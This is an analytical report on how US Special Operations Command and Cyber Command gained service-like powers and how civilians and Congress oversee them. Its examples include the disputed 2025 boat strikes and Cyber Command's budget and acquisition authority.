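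Hegseth seems to have used the exception for selected missions in section 167 to give the job to a headquarters under Special Operations Command, but he may have relied on another authority. The written orders would help settle this. In *Reed Statement on Congressional Investigation of Trump's Boat Strike Campaign*, Reed asked the department to give them to the Senate.

Several checks did take place that day. Intelligence analysts tracked the boat before the attack, and Bradley consulted his headquarters' top lawyer before the first strike and again before the second. According to a lawmaker who spoke anonymously to The Intercept, Bradley later told members of Congress that the lawyer had considered the second strike lawful and that, after some initial debate, nobody in the room objected. The lawyer has not given a public account.

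All of these people worked for Bradley or with him. Todd Huntley, a former Navy lawyer who advised special operations task forces, told The Intercept that commanders typically reassign a lawyer they no longer trust, such as one who always seems to say no. Any command has this weakness, however, including the regional ones. Southern Command's top lawyer reportedly warned in August that the planned strikes could be extrajudicial killings, and the Justice Department overruled him, according to Particle News' *DOJ Overruled SOUTHCOM JAG on Boat Strike Legality as Pentagon Denies Objections*. The Pentagon denies that any of its lawyers objected.

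Accounts of Hegseth's order conflict. A person with direct knowledge of the operation told the Washington Post that "the order was to kill everybody" (reprinted in the Daily Herald as *Hegseth order on first Caribbean boat strike, officials say*). The Pentagon called the report completely false. After a classified briefing, Republican Senator Tom Cotton said Bradley had been "very clear" that he received no such order. Representative Adam Smith, a Democrat who was also briefed, described the order as "destroy the drugs, kill the 11 people on the boat", according to This Is Tucson. Hegseth said he had moved on to his next meeting after the first strike and learned of the second a couple of hours later (PBS's *Hegseth says he 'didn't stick around' after giving order* (2025)).

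The explanations for the second strike also differ. Bradley reportedly said at the time that the survivors could call other traffickers to collect them and their cargo. His headquarters told the White House that the strike was meant to sink the wreck because it might endanger other ships. A US official later said that Bradley had not seen the men's waving as a "two-arm surrender". The Pentagon's manual on the law of war forbids attacks on people left helpless by a shipwreck, even if they have not surrendered.

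The military changed its procedures after September 2 to emphasize rescuing survivors, the Daily Herald reports, though it is unclear who ordered the change. In October US forces picked up two men who had survived a strike and sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. Joint Special Operations Command was still running the strikes, so the change did not require a new chain of command.

The Republican chairs of both armed services committees ended their inquiries in December 2025 after watching the full video, according to NOTUS's *Senate Armed Services chair says no evidence of war crimes*. Reed wanted an independent military investigation. Finley's *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate U.S. military's boat strikes in Latin America* (2026) reports that the department's inspector general announced an evaluation in May 2026 of whether the strikes had followed the military's established targeting process.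 The evaluation may not settle the main dispute, because a strike could follow that process and still be illegal.

In November 2026 Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, filed eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth, including one for extrajudicial killings. According to *Hegseth calls boat strikes 'lawful' and 'successful' after calls for impeachment* (Roza, 2026), Hegseth replied that every operation was lawful and ordered by the President.

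If the two roles had been separated and Special Operations Command could only prepare forces, Hegseth would have had to direct the strikes through Holsey. A regional commander with doubts might have delayed them or insisted on clearer rules about survivors, but Hegseth could also have found a more willing commander.

Southern Command later took charge, and by mid-2026 one of its task forces was leading the campaign, according to the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026). In August the command announced a strike by another task force, which Holsey's successor, General Francis Donovan, had created to "accelerate, synchronize, and execute" such attacks (U.S. Southern Command's *Lethal Kinetic Strike, August 23, 2026* (2026)). How much of the work special operations units still do is not public.

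The strikes continued at about the same rate under the normal arrangement. The Pentagon had counted 21 strikes and 82 deaths in the first three months. From April through June 2026, US forces hit at least 19 boats and killed an estimated 56 people. By November 10, the campaign had killed at least 240 people. A strike on November 30 killed six more (Ceder 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*).

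## Who supervises a command that acts like a military service?

Two civilian assistant secretaries of defense supervise the commands, one for special operations and one for cyber. Each has authority over how their command organizes, trains and equips its forces, but not over its operations. The special operations office has struggled because it has few staff, frequent changes of leadership and no purchasing authority of its own. Congress has stronger powers, especially over money, but it depends on the Pentagon for much of its information.

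The general who leads the Army answers to a civilian, the Secretary of the Army. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary can direct officers to report "on any matter". At Special Operations Command, the commander received the purchasing powers, and the civilian with clear authority over how he used them was the Secretary of Defense, who was also responsible for the rest of the department.

### From the 1986 law to section 922

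Congress tried to deal with this problem when it created Special Operations Command. The same law established an Assistant Secretary of Defense for Special Operations and Low-Intensity Conflict (small wars and other fighting short of conventional war). Defense Media Network's *SOCOM at 25* calls this official the "Secretary of SOF" (special operations forces).

For the first thirty years, that title overstated the assistant secretary's role. Even after the long initial vacancy ended, the assistant secretary mostly coordinated with the command on administrative matters and reviewed its budget documents, according to GAO. Congress had given the office "overall supervision" of special operations but hadn't put the commander's work on budgets, training and requirements under the assistant secretary's control.

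In December 2016, Congress amended section 167 of the U.S. Code so that the commander does the command's service-like work "subject to the authority, direction, and control" of the assistant secretary. The change was in section 922 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2017. Congress also set out an administrative chain of command from the President to the Secretary of Defense, then to the assistant secretary, and then to the commander. The negotiators who finished the bill called the assistant secretary's new role "service secretary-like".

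The assistant secretary's role only partly resembles a service secretary's because Congress did not transfer the power to buy equipment. GAO found that the assistant secretary has none of the purchasing powers that the service secretaries and the commander hold. The assistant secretary can refuse to approve the budget for an aircraft but does not direct the official who buys it.

The assistant secretary also has two bosses. On training and equipment, the assistant secretary reports directly to the Secretary of Defense, and "no officer below the Secretary may intervene" unless the President directs otherwise. Derrick Anderson, the present assistant secretary, quoted that rule as a nominee in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Mr. Derrick Anderson*. But on policy for counterterrorism and irregular warfare, the assistant secretary reports to the Under Secretary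 of Defense for Policy. For years the under secretary's office also handled much of the hiring, office space and computer support for the assistant secretary's staff.

### The changes of 2020 and 2021

The department was slow to put section 922 into practice. In May 2019, GAO reported that the department had planned actions without setting timeframes and hadn't clearly described who was responsible for what.

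In November 2020 Christopher Miller, the acting Secretary of Defense, moved the assistant secretary's post out of the policy office. He gave it budget authority similar to a service secretary's and a role in 19 senior leadership forums. Six months later Secretary Lloyd Austin moved the post back into the policy office, but he kept its role in the forums and its direct line to the Secretary on training and equipment. The department also rewrote the post's charter to include the new budget role.

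The assistant secretary's presence in those forums seems to have helped. A senior official at the command told GAO it was a significant benefit because it brought useful feedback to the command's leaders. In May 2022 the assistant secretary also revived the Special Operations Policy and Oversight Council, where Pentagon offices are supposed to settle special operations questions. Congress had written the council into law in section 922, but it hadn't met for more than five years. The assistant secretary's staff blamed the lack of a Senate-confirmed leader, while a senior official at the command blamed the shortage of staff.

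In December 2020 the Deputy Secretary of Defense also transferred authority over the command's special access programs from the commander to the assistant secretary. These are classified programs with extra limits on who may know about them. Outside supervision matters most for them because so few people are allowed to ask about them. The assistant secretary's staff said the commander's authority over the programs had made supervision difficult. By June 2023 the assistant secretary's office had handed some of the work back to the command because it didn't have enough people, and its own officials said this had weakened oversight.

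### A staff of 56

The Secretariat for Special Operations is the assistant secretary's staff for training, equipment and budgets. It grew from 22 people in October 2018 to 56 in September 2023. In 2022 the secretariat estimated that it needed 80 people, or 94 with an allowance for leave and unexpected work.

An office's estimate of its own needs deserves some skepticism, and Air Force specialists who reviewed this one said that the extra 14 people required more justification. But in March 2023 the secretariat had only 11 people to oversee the programs, budget and purchases of a command that received about $14 billion a year, and it thought it needed about 27. It could point to specific work it wasn't doing because it lacked staff. The command drafted its own budget, which the secretariat then reviewed and approved. Command officials told GAO that more secretariat staff working on the budget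 would help, so the command was not simply trying to avoid supervision.

Some of the obstacles were more ordinary. In 2019 the Pentagon began moving the secretariat to an office building in Alexandria, Virginia, and nine people left as a result. The secretariat returned to the Pentagon in May 2020, but its rooms were scattered and some staff had to share desks. It asked for direct access to the command's computer networks in October 2019 but did not get onto the Secret network until August 2023. Until then, its staff often had to email the command for information or walk to the command's Pentagon office. Rank was also a problem, because fairly junior civilians sometimes had to supervise generals and admirals.

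Congress has repeatedly pressed the department to staff the secretariat properly. But it has also contributed to the shortage by limiting the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which includes the secretariat, to 4,300 people.

For comparison, the U.S. Code allows the Secretary of the Army's office and the Army Staff a combined total of up to 3,250 people, including as many as 67 generals. The Army has roughly 1.2 million soldiers and civilians, counting the National Guard and Reserve, so the limit allows about one headquarters staff member for every 370 people. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts Special Operations Command at about 70,000 people, or one member of the secretariat for every 1,250.

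This comparison exaggerates the gap in civilian supervision. The Army's 3,250 is a legal limit, which may be higher than the actual number, and it includes the Army Staff, who work for the service's top general. Their counterparts in special operations work at the command's own headquarters. The secretariat also has less to supervise, because the services still handle pay, bases and common equipment. But the secretariat would need to grow a great deal to check the command's work as closely as a service secretary's office can.

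Frequent changes in leadership make the shortage worse. Thirteen people have held or filled the assistant secretary's post since 2017, while the command has had four commanders. The turnover matters more because the two offices have few written rules for working together. Officials on both sides told GAO in 2023 that their dealings were often "personality driven". For example, the command told the assistant secretary's office about awards for valor, but an official there knew of no document that required it to. Each new assistant secretary may therefore have to work out again what the command will share.

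### The position in 2026

Congress passed more laws on the subject in 2018, 2021, 2022 and December 2024. The latest, section 907 of the fiscal 2025 authorization act, ordered the department to "fully implement" the assistant secretary's position by December 2025, including rules for taking part in important meetings. In the 1980s Congress had likewise needed several laws to give the commander control of the special operations budget.

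The department has made progress on paper. In January 2025 the assistant secretary's office issued a procedure for writing its oversight policies and signed an agreement with the policy office about hiring, space and computers. GAO then closed two of the three recommendations it made in 2024 but left open the third, which called for a better staffing plan. In April 2026 Anderson and Bradley told the Senate that the department had separated the secretariat from the policy office and organized it like a service secretariat. The secretariat also has a new directorate to analyze the size and design of the force independently. Such analysis might have helped the command decide how many Armed Overwatch planes to buy.

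GAO was more critical in June 2026, finding that the assistant secretary still couldn't supervise the command's purchases effectively, partly because the two offices disagreed about access to information. In February 2025 the assistant secretary's staff asked to attend a briefing on a major program, and the command's acquisition executive refused. That November the command held a two-day meeting with contractors and others about problems with Armed Overwatch, and the assistant secretary's staff learned of it only afterwards.

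The command said that it had split its monthly reviews into two parts, and that the assistant secretary's staff still attended the part where they got the same information as before. It said it had closed the November meeting because discussions with contractors were sensitive. Those reasons may be sincere, but a supervisor who hears about problems only in meetings the command chooses to open is at a serious disadvantage. Neither office had written rules on who could attend.

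As of March 2026, the assistant secretary had two Pentagon positions for monitoring the command's purchases. The people in them follow 11 of the command's 80 or more unclassified programs and concentrate on six the assistant secretary has labeled "special interest". Watching a few programs is sensible for a small office, and it seems to have chosen the right ones, since four of the five special interest programs that GAO could examine were late, by between 19 months and almost five years.

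Monitoring a program does not guarantee control over it. The assistant secretary made Armed Overwatch a special interest program in March 2022, but two months later the command again approved the figure of 75 aircraft, still without an analysis to support it.

Most of the evidence in the 2026 audit comes from before Anderson's reorganization, and the Senate confirmed him only in December 2025, so the new structure may work better. But an official in his office said in January 2026 that it did not intend to add positions to monitor purchases. The office had earlier wanted to make its own cost estimates for the command's programs, which two people seem unlikely to be able to do.

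The assistant secretary also has two conflicting duties, to question the command's budget and to argue for it inside the department and in Congress. Service secretaries have the same two duties, but they have much larger staffs, some of whom can spend their time questioning the budget.

### The civilian post for cyber

Congress set up a similar arrangement for Cyber Command in the same act of December 2016. It put much of the commander's administrative work under the Principal Cyber Advisor, a civilian who advises the Secretary of Defense. Section 167b of the U.S. Code, *Unified combatant command for cyber operations*, gives the advisor authority over the command's administration and support, including the readiness and organization of cyber forces, equipment that only they need, and civilian personnel.

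Congress excluded operations from the adviser's authority, as well as personnel and equipment matters that aren't specific to cyber, which remain with the services. If a Cyber Command team is short of trained analysts the Army is supposed to supply, the adviser can press the commander about the team's readiness but can't order the Army to recruit more.

The cyber adviser has a clearer role than the special operations office on one point, the oversight of purchasing. In December 2022 Congress ordered Cyber Command to set up a purchasing office for its main set of connected cyber systems, and it named the adviser as one of three senior civilians who must oversee the head of that office.

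By law, the adviser now also serves as Assistant Secretary of Defense for Cyber Policy. The department established that office on March 20, 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *With new authorities and assistant secretary, DOD prepares for next generation*. General Timothy Haugh, who then led Cyber Command, said it was "clearly Congress's vision" that the new office should come to supervise his command as the special operations office supervises Special Operations Command. This was a modest goal, because the special operations office was itself doing poorly at the time.

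Katherine Sutton now holds both cyber posts. Sutton (2026) explained the division to the House Armed Services Committee in *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*. As assistant secretary, she supervises the department's cyber policy. As adviser, she has authority over Cyber Command's administration and support, but not over matters in the operational chain of command. She can therefore help decide the policy on cyber operations, but she doesn't order particular ones. Sutton also said that she had reorganized her office to strengthen "strategic oversight of cyberspace operations", which in context seems to refer to policy and accountability rather than directing operations.

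The audits of 2019, 2024 and 2026 covered only the special operations office, so they don't show whether Sutton has enough staff or gets the information she needs. Her office is much newer, so it probably has at least some of the problems that the older one still has after forty years.

### Other checks on the commands

Neither assistant secretary has authority over missions. The special operations post had no Senate-confirmed holder when Admiral Bradley directed the boat strikes of September 2, 2025, but even a confirmed assistant secretary would have had no authority to stop the second strike. Anyone outside the operational chain has to restrain the commands by other means.

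Congress requires Cyber Command, like Special Operations Command, to have an inspector general who audits its purchases and contracts. An auditor inside the command can see its contracts early and knows how its offices work. The inspector general is a reasonable check on contracting officers who break the rules, but works for the commander and so is a weak check on one who wants to buy more airplanes than the command needs. The Defense Department's inspector general is outside both commands and is better placed to criticize their leaders.

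Congress's strongest check is its annual vote on funding. It can refuse to pay for a program without showing that anyone broke a rule. In 2020, for example, the armed services committees stopped the department from moving money into Armed Overwatch. Because special operations money has its own budget category, members can also see more easily what they are asked to approve.

Supervisors still need good information about each program. The assistant secretary's staff use the command's online purchasing database to help answer questions from Congress. When GAO checked eight large programs that were supposed to keep their current total cost estimates in the database, none had done so. The command was replacing the database, which may help. Budget power is also a poor way to control a single mission, because the mission is usually over long before members of Congress vote on the next budget.

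The Senate must confirm both commanders and both assistant secretaries, and it has the most leverage just before the vote. Before Anderson's vote, the Armed Services Committee asked him in writing how he would supervise the command's budget, readiness and ethics, and senators can hold him to his answers. After confirmation, senators can call officials to testify but can't easily remove them.

The department can also go for long periods without a confirmed assistant secretary. At a hearing in April 2025, Colby Jenkins, a deputy who was "performing the duties" of the post, spoke for the special operations office (Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, 2025). A temporary official is in a weak position to overrule a Senate-confirmed four-star commander who expects to stay for several years.

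Notice to Congress is the check that applies most directly to operations. Section 167b repeats section 167's rule that the command needs a legal basis outside the section for activities of the kind that would require notice to the intelligence committees. The rule makes it harder for the department to use these commands to get around the reporting rules, though it doesn't require any reporting itself.

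Cyber operations have a more direct rule. Section 395 of Title 10 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the armed services and appropriations committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation. The notice is valuable because the public may never hear of the operation, and the target may not know who was responsible. But it can come after the operation, when members of Congress can no longer prevent it. They can still question officials in private and change the law or the budget for future operations.

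In December 2019, while Special Operations Command was reviewing its culture and ethics, Congress also ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up procedures for notifying Congress of incidents, reprimands and awards involving special operations troops. It left the Secretary to write the guidance on which cases were serious enough to report.

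## How did Cyber Command gain similar powers?

Congress gave Cyber Command its powers in stages between 2015 and 2024. It first let the commander buy a small amount of equipment, then made Cyber Command a full combatant command, and finally gave the commander control of most spending on the main cyber teams. The military services still recruit and pay the people on those teams and manage the command's largest software programs.

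### Before and after 2010

In 2009 each service was building cyber forces in its own way, according to *Application of US Special Operations Command Model* (Pyburn, 2009). The Air Force planned four new cyber careers. The Army was comparing five options, and the cheapest, which added a skill label to existing jobs, had scored best. The Navy had a cyber specialty for enlisted sailors but planned none for officers, and the Marine Corps planned no cyber specialty at all. US Strategic Command was responsible for both cyber defense and cyber attack, but it had delegated the daily work to several headquarters under it.

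Pyburn, an Air Force officer who had worked at one of those headquarters, thought the Department of Defense should copy Special Operations Command. He suggested starting with a smaller command under Strategic Command, and the department created Cyber Command in that form in 2010. His paper, a student thesis, probably had little influence on the decision, but people were already comparing a possible cyber command to Special Operations Command before Cyber Command existed.

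The new command was responsible for cyber operations but depended on the services for its people and equipment. In 2012 the department authorized the Cyber Mission Force, made up of offensive, defensive and support teams that the services supply to the command. The force had 133 teams by 2020. Rudd (2026), who now leads the command, concedes in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* that the department "did not fully project" what it would take to sustain large-scale cyber operations.

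### A trial with $75 million

Congress first considered a separate budget category for the cyber teams, like the one for special operations. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2015, it asked the department to present the teams' spending that way. A year later it took a more cautious step, giving the commander limited acquisition authority in Section 807 of the fiscal 2016 act, capped at $75 million a year and expiring in 2021.

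Lonergan (2020) called the cap and the end date "training wheels" in *Cyber Command Needs New Acquisition Authorities*. Congress wanted to see how the command handled a small amount of money before deciding whether it was ready for its own budget category. Lonergan had worked for the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up and which recommended creating that category.

Congress had tried something similar with Joint Forces Command, which ran the military's joint warfighting experiments. Under section 167a, added to the U.S. Code in 2003, the Secretary of Defense could let the head of Joint Forces Command buy command and communications equipment, and anything else that helped forces from different services work together. The authority did not cover any system expected to cost $10 million or more to develop, or $50 million or more to buy. Congress set it to end in September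 2006, extended it, and eventually let it expire. For Cyber Command, Congress limited the total it could spend in a year rather than the size of each project.

Cyber Command started slowly. In 2017 its commander, Admiral Michael Rogers, told the House Armed Services Committee that it had not yet used the new authority. By March 2019 it had spent $44 million of that year's $75 million and expected to reach $60 million to $65 million by the end of the fiscal year. It had also filled only six of the ten jobs created to do the buying.

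This record was better than it looks. The command had spent 59 percent of the money about halfway through the fiscal year, and an office with four of its ten jobs empty will be slow to sign contracts. Lonergan argued that such a small trial could not show how the command would manage a real budget, and that Congress had given space programs their own budget category without a similar test. She was arguing for more authority, but her point about the trial's size is sound, because the trial mostly tested whether the command could hire ten people.

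Congress later lifted the cap, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command prepares to gain significant budget control*. The authority evidently continued past its original end date, since Rudd still listed acquisition among the command's powers in April 2026.

### The shared leadership with the National Security Agency

One officer leads both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and oversees the security of the government's most sensitive systems. This "dual hat" arrangement made the command's limited purchasing powers less of a problem. The NSA can buy its own tools and infrastructure, and Lonergan writes that the command benefits indirectly, although neither organization may spend its own funds to support the other. Rudd, who has a stake in the arrangement because he holds both jobs, says it lets him make decisions "at the speed of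 war". At a U.S. Senate hearing in April 2025, a senator spoke of its "absolute importance". President Trump asked for a recommendation on the future of the relationship in 2017, and Congress set conditions for the department to meet before splitting the jobs, but one officer still held both in 2026. Lonergan saw purchasing power as a step toward a safe separation, because the command would depend less on the NSA if it could buy more of its own tools.

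### A law copied from Special Operations Command

In section 923 of the fiscal 2017 act, which became law on December 23, 2016, Congress ordered the President to make Cyber Command a full combatant command. The act also added section 167b to the U.S. Code, and much of its text followed section 167, the law for Special Operations Command. Cyber Command's "principal function" was to prepare cyber forces for their missions. All cyber forces based in the United States belonged to it unless the Secretary of Defense directed otherwise. The commander also received most of the same service-like duties, such as preparing budget proposals, training forces, and validating and ranking requirements.

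In August 2017, Trump ordered that Cyber Command become a full combatant command. The change took effect in 2018, and Cyber Command no longer had to go through Strategic Command. In Defense News' *Cyber Command granted new, expanded authorities*, a Pentagon spokeswoman said the change was meant to put cyber operations under a single commander with a direct line to the Secretary of Defense, because they are "inherently time-sensitive".

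Trump's order also made Cyber Command the "joint force provider" and "joint force trainer" for cyber. As joint force provider, the command finds and recommends forces to meet other commands' requests, but it does not recruit anyone. As joint force trainer, it sets training standards that all the services' cyber teams must meet.

In February 2018 Rogers told the Senate that Congress wanted Cyber Command to be "something of a hybrid Command", similar to Special Operations Command. By then Congress had started to move away from that model.

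### How Congress changed the model

The first change came in December 2017, before Cyber Command became a full combatant command. Congress removed the subsection of section 167b on who commands cyber missions. The matching subsection of section 167 gives special operations missions to the regional commander by default. Section 167b now has no rule of its own on the question, so if the target is a server in Germany, nothing in the section favors European Command over Cyber Command, and the President and the Secretary of Defense can decide who is in charge.

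A rule based on geography doesn't suit cyber operations very well. A Russian hacking group might work from Moscow, rent servers in Brazil and attack a company in Japan, which would involve three regional commands. A House aide made a similar argument to Defense News about a related power, the authority to shift cyber teams from one command's priorities to another's. Rogers had recently received some of that authority. The original plan was to tie teams permanently to particular commands, but he told the Senate this was "not going to get us where we need to be".

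Regional commanders had reasons to object. Katherine Charlet, a former Pentagon cyber official, said that a commander's planning suffers if a team arrives and then leaves six months later. Such turnover could also slow efforts to make cyber operations a normal part of regional plans. But there were too few teams to assign some permanently to every commander, and the department mostly sided with Rogers. Under a command plan that Trump approved in November 2017, Cyber Command became responsible for planning and carrying out cyber operations worldwide.

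The second change took effect on January 1, 2021. Congress deleted the sentence about preparing forces and said the command's new "principal mission" was "to direct, synchronize, and coordinate military cyberspace planning and operations". It also dropped the rule that all US-based cyber forces belonged to the command. The Secretary now assigns some of them to the command through the department's usual process for distributing forces, and the rest stay with other combatant commands or the services.

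Unlike Special Operations Command, which mainly prepares forces, Cyber Command mainly directs operations. Congress later gave it powers to prepare forces too.

Those added powers are still substantial, because Congress barely changed the list of service-like duties in section 167b. But section 167b doesn't include one important duty that section 167 gives the head of Special Operations Command: developing and buying special equipment. Cyber Command's purchasing authority started with section 807.

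### Control of the budget

Congress made the largest addition to Cyber Command's powers at the end of 2021, less than a year after redefining it as an operational command. Section 1507 of the fiscal 2022 act made the commander responsible for "directly controlling and managing" the money used to train, equip, operate and sustain the Cyber Mission Force. The department calls this power enhanced budget control. The commander now writes a multi-year spending plan for the force, as a service does, and sends Congress budget documents separate from the services'. The commander does this under the authority of the Principal Cyber Advisor, the civilian who supervises the command's service-like work.

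The commander gained the new power in two steps. From January 2022, the commander controlled how the command spent money already in the budget. Control over planning future budgets was to begin with fiscal 2024. Congress passed that year's spending bill almost six months late, so the full authority took effect only in late March 2024, DefenseScoop reports.

Lieutenant General Charles Moore, then Cyber Command's deputy commander, gave the main reason in March 2022. He said the command was responsible for defending the country and the Defense Department's networks from serious cyberattacks but oversaw only about $600 million of a budget of $40 billion to $50 billion. He called this a "significant mismatch" between money, authority and responsibility.

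Moore's comparison overstates the gap because his total was the department's whole information technology budget, which pays for a lot of ordinary computing. General Paul Nakasone, who led the command after Rogers, gave a fairer comparison in testimony in 2019. Of the $9.6 billion the President requested for cyber in fiscal 2020, 6 percent was for Cyber Command's headquarters. Much of the rest was for things the services themselves needed, so the command's share would have been small under any sensible arrangement. But the command had little control over the money for its own teams and their main systems.

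General Timothy Haugh, who took over Cyber Command in February 2024, gave another reason. He said the department had expected its normal purchasing system to supply what the cyber teams needed, but "we've had to generate our capabilities inside our force". Haugh's complaint was that the services' purchasing system didn't suit the work, whereas the lawmakers who gave Special Operations Command its budget had accused the services of diverting money.

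Congress gave the commander control of the money without creating the separate budget category that Lonergan and the Solarium Commission wanted. In the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Budget Estimates* (2024), Cyber Command's research money appears under two broad existing categories, "General Purpose Forces" and "Intelligence and Communications". The command's separate budget documents partly make up for the lack of a separate category by showing members of Congress what they are paying for.

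Cyber equipment is also harder to define than special operations equipment. In 2019 Nakasone counted a purchase as "cyber-peculiar" if it supported offensive cyber operations, defensive cyber operations or the running of the department's networks, a much broader test than the one for special operations. An ordinary office router might qualify. Section 1507 mostly avoids the problem because Congress defined the commander's budget by who uses the money, the Cyber Mission Force, rather than by what kind of equipment it buys.

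Lonergan points out that the services have few ordinary cyber weapons that Cyber Command could modify, whereas Special Operations Command modifies their aircraft. A cyber tool may also work against only one target, and it can become useless when the target updates its software. Cyber Command therefore needs more systems designed for it from the beginning, which is difficult for a new purchasing office.

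### One system before and after 2024

The command's main shared systems are known together as the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture. It has six parts, according to DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)*, a report from the Pentagon's independent test office:

- Unified Platform, which connects the command's cyber systems and runs its main data store
- a command and control system, which helps commanders follow and direct operations
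- a training environment, where teams practice and rehearse missions
- the Joint Common Access Platform, which teams use to launch operations against approved targets
- software tools
- sensors.

Cyber Command asked for $62.5 million to buy sensors and related equipment in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request*. This equipment includes the portable kits that teams use to search for intruders on a network.

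Unified Platform shows what budget control changed. Cyber Command needed the system, but the Air Force paid for it and ran the program. The Air Force chose five companies, including Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin, to develop upgrades. Each received a two-year contract worth $24 million, according to Defense Daily's *Five Companies Developing Unified Platform Upgrades*. If the command wanted another feature, the Air Force had to find the money in a budget that also paid for fighters and tankers.

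In fiscal 2024 the services and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the department's networks, moved their money for such systems to Cyber Command. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Budget Estimates* (2023) says they did this to comply with section 1507. The command requested $138.6 million for Unified Platform and related data systems for fiscal 2024 and $106.1 million for 2025. Its research budget for the common access platform and related infrastructure rose from nothing to $170.2 million.

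When the funding moved to the command, the program managers stayed with the Air Force, which continued to run the program. The command now reimburses the Air Force for the cost.

| Unified Platform | Before fiscal 2024 | Since fiscal 2024 | After the planned transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the requirement? | Cyber Command | Cyber Command | Cyber Command |
| Who pays? | Air Force | Cyber Command | Cyber Command |
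| Who manages the program? | Air Force | Air Force | Cyber Command |

A new feature for Unified Platform now competes for money with Cyber Command's other projects instead of with fighter jets. This should help the command get what it wants sooner. But the Air Force no longer has much reason to ask whether the feature is worth the cost, as the Navy did when Special Operations Command wanted expensive systems on the CV-22 Osprey. The Air Force managers can still object that a request is impractical, but Cyber Command would lose that outside opinion too once it manages the program itself.

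### The transfer due by December 2027

Congress ordered the last step in section 1509 of the fiscal 2023 act. The Secretary of Defense must set up a program executive office inside Cyber Command and transfer management of the shared systems from the services to that office. The transfer must happen by December 23, 2027, or sooner if the office has enough staff and money and the commander decides it is ready. Congress also required the Secretary to give the office enough authority to "compel and enforce compliance" with its decisions, which is meant to keep the services' program managers from ignoring it.

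Executive Gov reported that in 2024 each of the six program offices had its own software development platform. Khoi Nguyen, the command's acquisition executive, said that combining them would reduce duplication and leave fewer weaknesses for hackers to exploit. *CYBERCOM Wields ‘Service-Like’ Authority as It Combines USAF, Army Programs* (Hadley, 2024) reported that the command was already setting up the new office that June.

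Progress since then has been slow. The test office found that the command was still setting up the program executive office in fiscal 2025, though it had created a joint office to manage software for several offensive systems. In April 2026 Rudd still described the programs as "Service-managed". The command could already pay for them, and the department was working to give it "milestone decision authority" as well. This is the power to decide whether a program may move to its next stage.

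The services are also still building their own purchasing offices. On July 31, 2026, the Army set up Project Manager Cyber Warfare, according to *Army Establishes New Project Management Offices for Cyber Warfare & Space Missions* (Jamison, 2026). The Army also has to buy cyber equipment for its own units, so the new office doesn't necessarily mean that it is trying to keep the command's programs. But the command may have to compete with the Army for experienced program managers.

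With about a year left, the command could formally meet the deadline fairly easily, since the Secretary can sign an order moving the programs. Finding enough people to run them will be harder. Special Operations Command had a similar problem in the late 1980s, when it gained control of its budget with a much smaller staff than the services had.

The test office reported that nobody had carried out operational tests of the six parts working together in fiscal 2025, and that there was too little data to judge whether the whole architecture was effective. The services kept releasing software after limited testing, partly because their testers couldn't keep up with the frequent updates. The services deserve some of the blame, but the office also advised the command to finish writing the requirements for the whole architecture, as it had in its two previous annual reports. Congress had made the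 commander solely responsible for those requirements in December 2022. More control over purchasing won't fix this delay, because the command already has the authority to write the requirements.

### How much the command controls now

Enhanced budget control gives the command "nearly $4 billion" to manage, according to Rudd. That is more than six times the $600 million Moore mentioned in 2022, and more than 50 times the original cap on purchases. Most of the growth came from moving existing money out of other organizations' budgets, so it doesn't mean the country is spending six times as much on cyber operations.

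For fiscal 2027 the department requested nearly $20.5 billion for all its cyber activities, including $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations, according to MeriTalk. The command's current $4 billion equals about a fifth of the total request and half of the amount for operations. These shares are approximate because Rudd's $4 billion figure isn't from the 2027 request. Much of the remaining money goes to protecting networks and encrypting information across the department, and Cyber Command has no obvious reason to manage all of that.

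The command can now also shift its own priorities quickly. It requested $138 million for artificial intelligence in cyber operations in fiscal 2027, an increase of 2,660 percent, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). The percentage is high mostly because the previous year's figure was only about $5 million. The idea was not the command's alone, since Congress had been pushing the department to use more AI in cyber operations since fiscal 2023.

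The services still make most personnel decisions. Congress left military pay and the services' support for buildings and bases out of section 1507, so the $4 billion doesn't cover the salaries of service members on the cyber teams. The services also recruit those members, give them much of their training, and decide their assignments and promotions. Like the head of Special Operations Command, Cyber Command's commander can monitor promotions but can't make them.

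The services even help direct operations. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each lead a headquarters under Cyber Command that conducts cyber operations to support other combatant commands. The Army also helps Cyber Command hire its civilian staff.

A reform approved in 2025 is supposed to make the commander's powers work better with those of the services, but the services will still provide the people.

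## Have these powers fixed Cyber Command, or does it need a separate service?

Cyber Command's control of money has helped it train people, but the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps still decide who joins its teams, how long they stay and who earns promotion. A reform plan that the Department of Defense approved in November 2025 gives the command more say over careers, though parts of it will take until 2033. Supporters of a separate Cyber Force think the plan doesn't address the main problem. Their proposal failed in a Senate committee by one vote in June 2026.

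### Operators who leave too soon

Suppose the Army trains a soldier to break into foreign computer networks and sends her to one of Cyber Command's teams. After three years the Army tells her to move to an unrelated job, where her skills will fade. A private company offers to double or triple her pay, and she leaves. The Pentagon described much the same pattern in a summary of its reform plan, which the Senate Armed Services Committee has posted, and conceded that many operators had left this way. The pay comparison comes from Breaking Defense's *Pentagon releases ‘revised’ plan to boost cyber talent, ‘domain mastery’*, which also reports that the rotations left gaps in the teams.

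These problems predate the command's budget powers. The Cyber Mission Force reached what the department called full operational capacity in 2018, with 133 teams and about 6,200 people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026). It now has 147 teams. But former officials told Breaking Defense that the force had poor readiness almost from the beginning, so it evidently lacked enough skilled operators even with all its teams in place.

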